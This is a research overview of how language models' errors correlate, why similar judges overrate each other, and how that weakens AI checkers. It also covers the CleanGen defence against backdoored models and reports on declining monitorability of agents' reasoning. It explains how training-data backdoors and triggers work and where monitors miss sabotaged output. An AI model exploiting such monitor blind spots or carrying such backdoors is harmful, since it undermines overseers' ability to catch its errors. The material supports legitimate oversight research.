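Two large studies from 2025 measured how much language models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used existing answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, it counted how often they had picked the same wrong answer.

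On the larger leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with the 13% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the smaller one, where every question had four options, the figures were 60% and 33%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

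When questions have four options, two models can both be wrong but choose different answers, and a checker can catch the error from their disagreement. In the first example, if the models chose wrong answers at random, agreement would hide 10% of the strong model's errors instead of 30%. If they chose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both were wrong, agreement would hide 18%.

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the smaller leaderboard, two models from different companies pick the same wrong answer about 74% of the time if both are one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and about 58% of the time if one is a standard deviation above and the other a standard deviation below. A weaker model is therefore a more independent check than another strong one, but its errors still match the strong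 model's much more often than they would if both guessed at random.

Kim and colleagues also tried using one model, the judge, as the answer key for the others. This overrated models less accurate than the judge, because it counted shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate ones. As judge, the weak model in the first example would mark the strong model right on only 68% of questions and a perfect model right on 70%.

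### Similarity and the weaker judge

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measures shared errors with a score called CAPA. Like Fleiss' kappa, CAPA divides the observed agreement above chance by the largest possible agreement above chance. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared.

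A weaker model can miss many of a stronger model's errors even when their CAPA score is low. In the example with ρ = 0.2, the models agree on 72% of questions and would agree on 68% by chance, so CAPA is only about 0.12 (treating each answer as certain). Yet the weaker model gives the same wrong answer for 70% of the stronger model's errors, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal those errors.

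The researchers then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others on 8,707 difficult questions. The judges marked each written answer right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers measured similarity and true accuracy using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. The more similar models were often more accurate too, which explains part of the correlation. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

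For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B's 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions, at 51% compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model. The effect of similarity was generally stronger for smaller judges. This is a problem for developers who want to use a small model as the checker, particularly if it comes from the same family as the model it checks.

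Another experiment by Goel and colleagues shows that a weaker model can supply knowledge that a stronger one lacks. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on a task, then trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the smaller models' answers. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. The gains were larger where the two models' errors had been less similar.

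The researchers also trained the larger models on the correct answers to estimate the most they could learn. These models still got some questions wrong that the smaller models got right. On those questions, the larger models trained on the smaller models' answers were right 42% of the time. Some of the disagreements that look like noise in the first example would therefore be real corrections.

Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. All the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, and the researchers note that it shows correlation, not causation.

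*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how much agreement is suspicious depends on how often independent models would agree. Suppose two models always get the easy half of a test right, and on the other half each is right half the time, independently. Each model is wrong on 25% of the test, so multiplying their error rates predicts that both will be wrong on 6.25% of questions, but they will both be wrong on 12.5% because they find the same questions hard. A shared error gets past a checker whether it comes from a hard question or from similar training. But the cause matters when a developer chooses a replacement, because a checker with different training would help only with errors that come from similar training.

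### Newer models as checkers

Most of the models in those two studies are now old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that pick the better of two answers. On 400 pairs of answers, the three were right about 92% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation. Among the six leading models in the study, pairs from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, and pairs of Gemini models had 0.40.

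Five small open models were right only 66% of the time on average, but the correlation between a small model's errors and a leading model's was 0.07. Choosing the better of two answers has two possible outcomes, so the earlier formula roughly estimates how each kind of checker would perform. The table assumes a strong model that makes 80 errors in 1,000 judgments.

| Checker | Accuracy | Correlation with the strong model's errors | Disagreements to review | Strong model's errors among them |
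|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 92% | 0.56 | 65 | 32 of 80 |
| Small open model | 66% | 0.07 | 348 | 44 of 80 |

The small model would expose more of the strong model's errors, but people would have to review more than five times as many disagreements. Which checker is better depends on how many disagreements the developer can have reviewed and how much harm a missed error would do.

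Adding weak judges to a vote doesn't reliably improve it either. When Hossain and colleagues added the five small models to six leading ones, the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a vote among only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. On 300 safety-related comparisons, where the leading models were barely more accurate than the small ones, the mixed group did best, with 71.3%.

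Even when two models' errors have a low average correlation, they can overlap almost completely on particular cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) selected 84 cases in which a cheaper model, grading text against a written rubric, was confidently wrong. Language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of 252 verdicts on these cases, compared with about 50% expected from their usual grading habits. For another cheaper model, the figures were 87% and 48%. Developers should therefore be wary of treating a checker's confidence as a sign that agreement is safe.

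### Comparing models one token at a time

In trusted monitoring, people decide what to do about a suspicious output. *CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that instead automatically replaces suspicious tokens while the stronger model is still writing. The method is designed for models with a backdoor, which an attacker creates by slipping altered examples into the training data. A backdoored model behaves normally until a prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then produces what the attacker wants.

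The method works as follows.

1. The suspect model, called the target, writes the next four tokens.
2. A reference model reads them and calculates the probability it would have given each one.
3. For each token, the software divides the target's probability by the reference's. The result is the token's suspicion score.
4. At the first token with a score of 20 or more, the software discards that token and everything after it. The reference supplies a replacement, and the target continues from there.

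If the target gives a token a probability of 90% and the reference gives it 0.1%, the score is 900 and the method removes the token. If the reference gives it 10%, the score is 9 and the token stays. No probability can exceed 100%, so the method never removes a token to which the reference gives more than 5%. The two models can therefore favour quite different tokens without the method removing any. This makes it more tolerant of a weaker reference than a test that flags every difference in their top choices.

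KL divergence averages the logarithm of this same ratio, but CleanGen checks every token separately and can catch a single extreme one.

Li and colleagues tested it on five backdoored models with about 7 billion parameters each. The helpfulness scores come from the first round of MT-bench, a standard chatbot test scored out of 10.

| What the attacker wanted | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CleanGen | Helpfulness, no defence | Helpfulness, CleanGen |
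|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions slanted for or against a subject | 35% | 2% | 5.08 | 5.11 |
| An extra command in computer code | 45% | 0% | 5.02 | 5.14 |
| Mentions of a particular brand | 20% | 0% | 6.10 | 6.09 |
| Harmful answers, in longer conversations | 65% | 2% | 6.31 | 6.30 |
| Harmful answers, to single prompts | 77% | 3% | 5.81 | 5.77 |

Further fine-tuning on clean data, a more familiar remedy, stopped the brand mentions, but the attack in longer conversations still succeeded 76% of the time. Producing each token took about 30% longer with CleanGen. Varying the cut-off between 5 and 50 made little difference, and no attack succeeded more than 4% of the time at any value in that range.

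On ordinary prompts, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens. That could mean a dozen false alarms in a 300-token answer, but each does little harm because the reference model usually supplies a reasonable replacement. The same rate would be a serious burden if a person had to investigate every flagged token.

The share of tokens CleanGen replaced was not a reliable sign of an attack. In the test with computer code, that share was smaller when the trigger was present than when it was absent, because the attacker's command, which printed "pwned!", was a tiny part of the program. An alarm based on the share of tokens that diverged would have ranked the sabotaged code as less suspicious.

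The reference must use the same tokeniser as the target and must not have the target's backdoor. If it did have that backdoor, both models would give the attacker's tokens a high probability, and the ratio would look normal. The reference doesn't have to be trustworthy in other respects. When Li and colleagues used references that contained a different attacker's backdoor, the original attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time.

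Li and colleagues describe the reference as less capable than the target, but the references they tested had 7 or 13 billion parameters, so their results provide little evidence about cases where the gap in ability is large. A target that reasons much better than its reference may depend on tokens to which the reference assigns very low probability. When the Qwen team replaced about one token in ten in a reasoning model's answers with tokens from the base model, the reasoning model lost nearly all of the benefit of its training.

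### Monitoring in late 2026

In practice, the monitor is often no weaker than the model it checks. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one frontier AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. A monitor of similar ability should raise fewer false alarms than a weaker one, but the results of Hossain and colleagues suggest that it may also share more of the agent's mistakes.

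The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews and warned that the conditions that oversight depends on were likely to weaken unless developers and governments intervened. The institute has since tracked the properties that make monitoring possible in models it tests before release. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected.

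OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about written reasoning. Base models that predict text better can solve more problems without writing out their steps, which leaves less for a monitor to read. OpenAI calls its measurements imperfect proxies but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.
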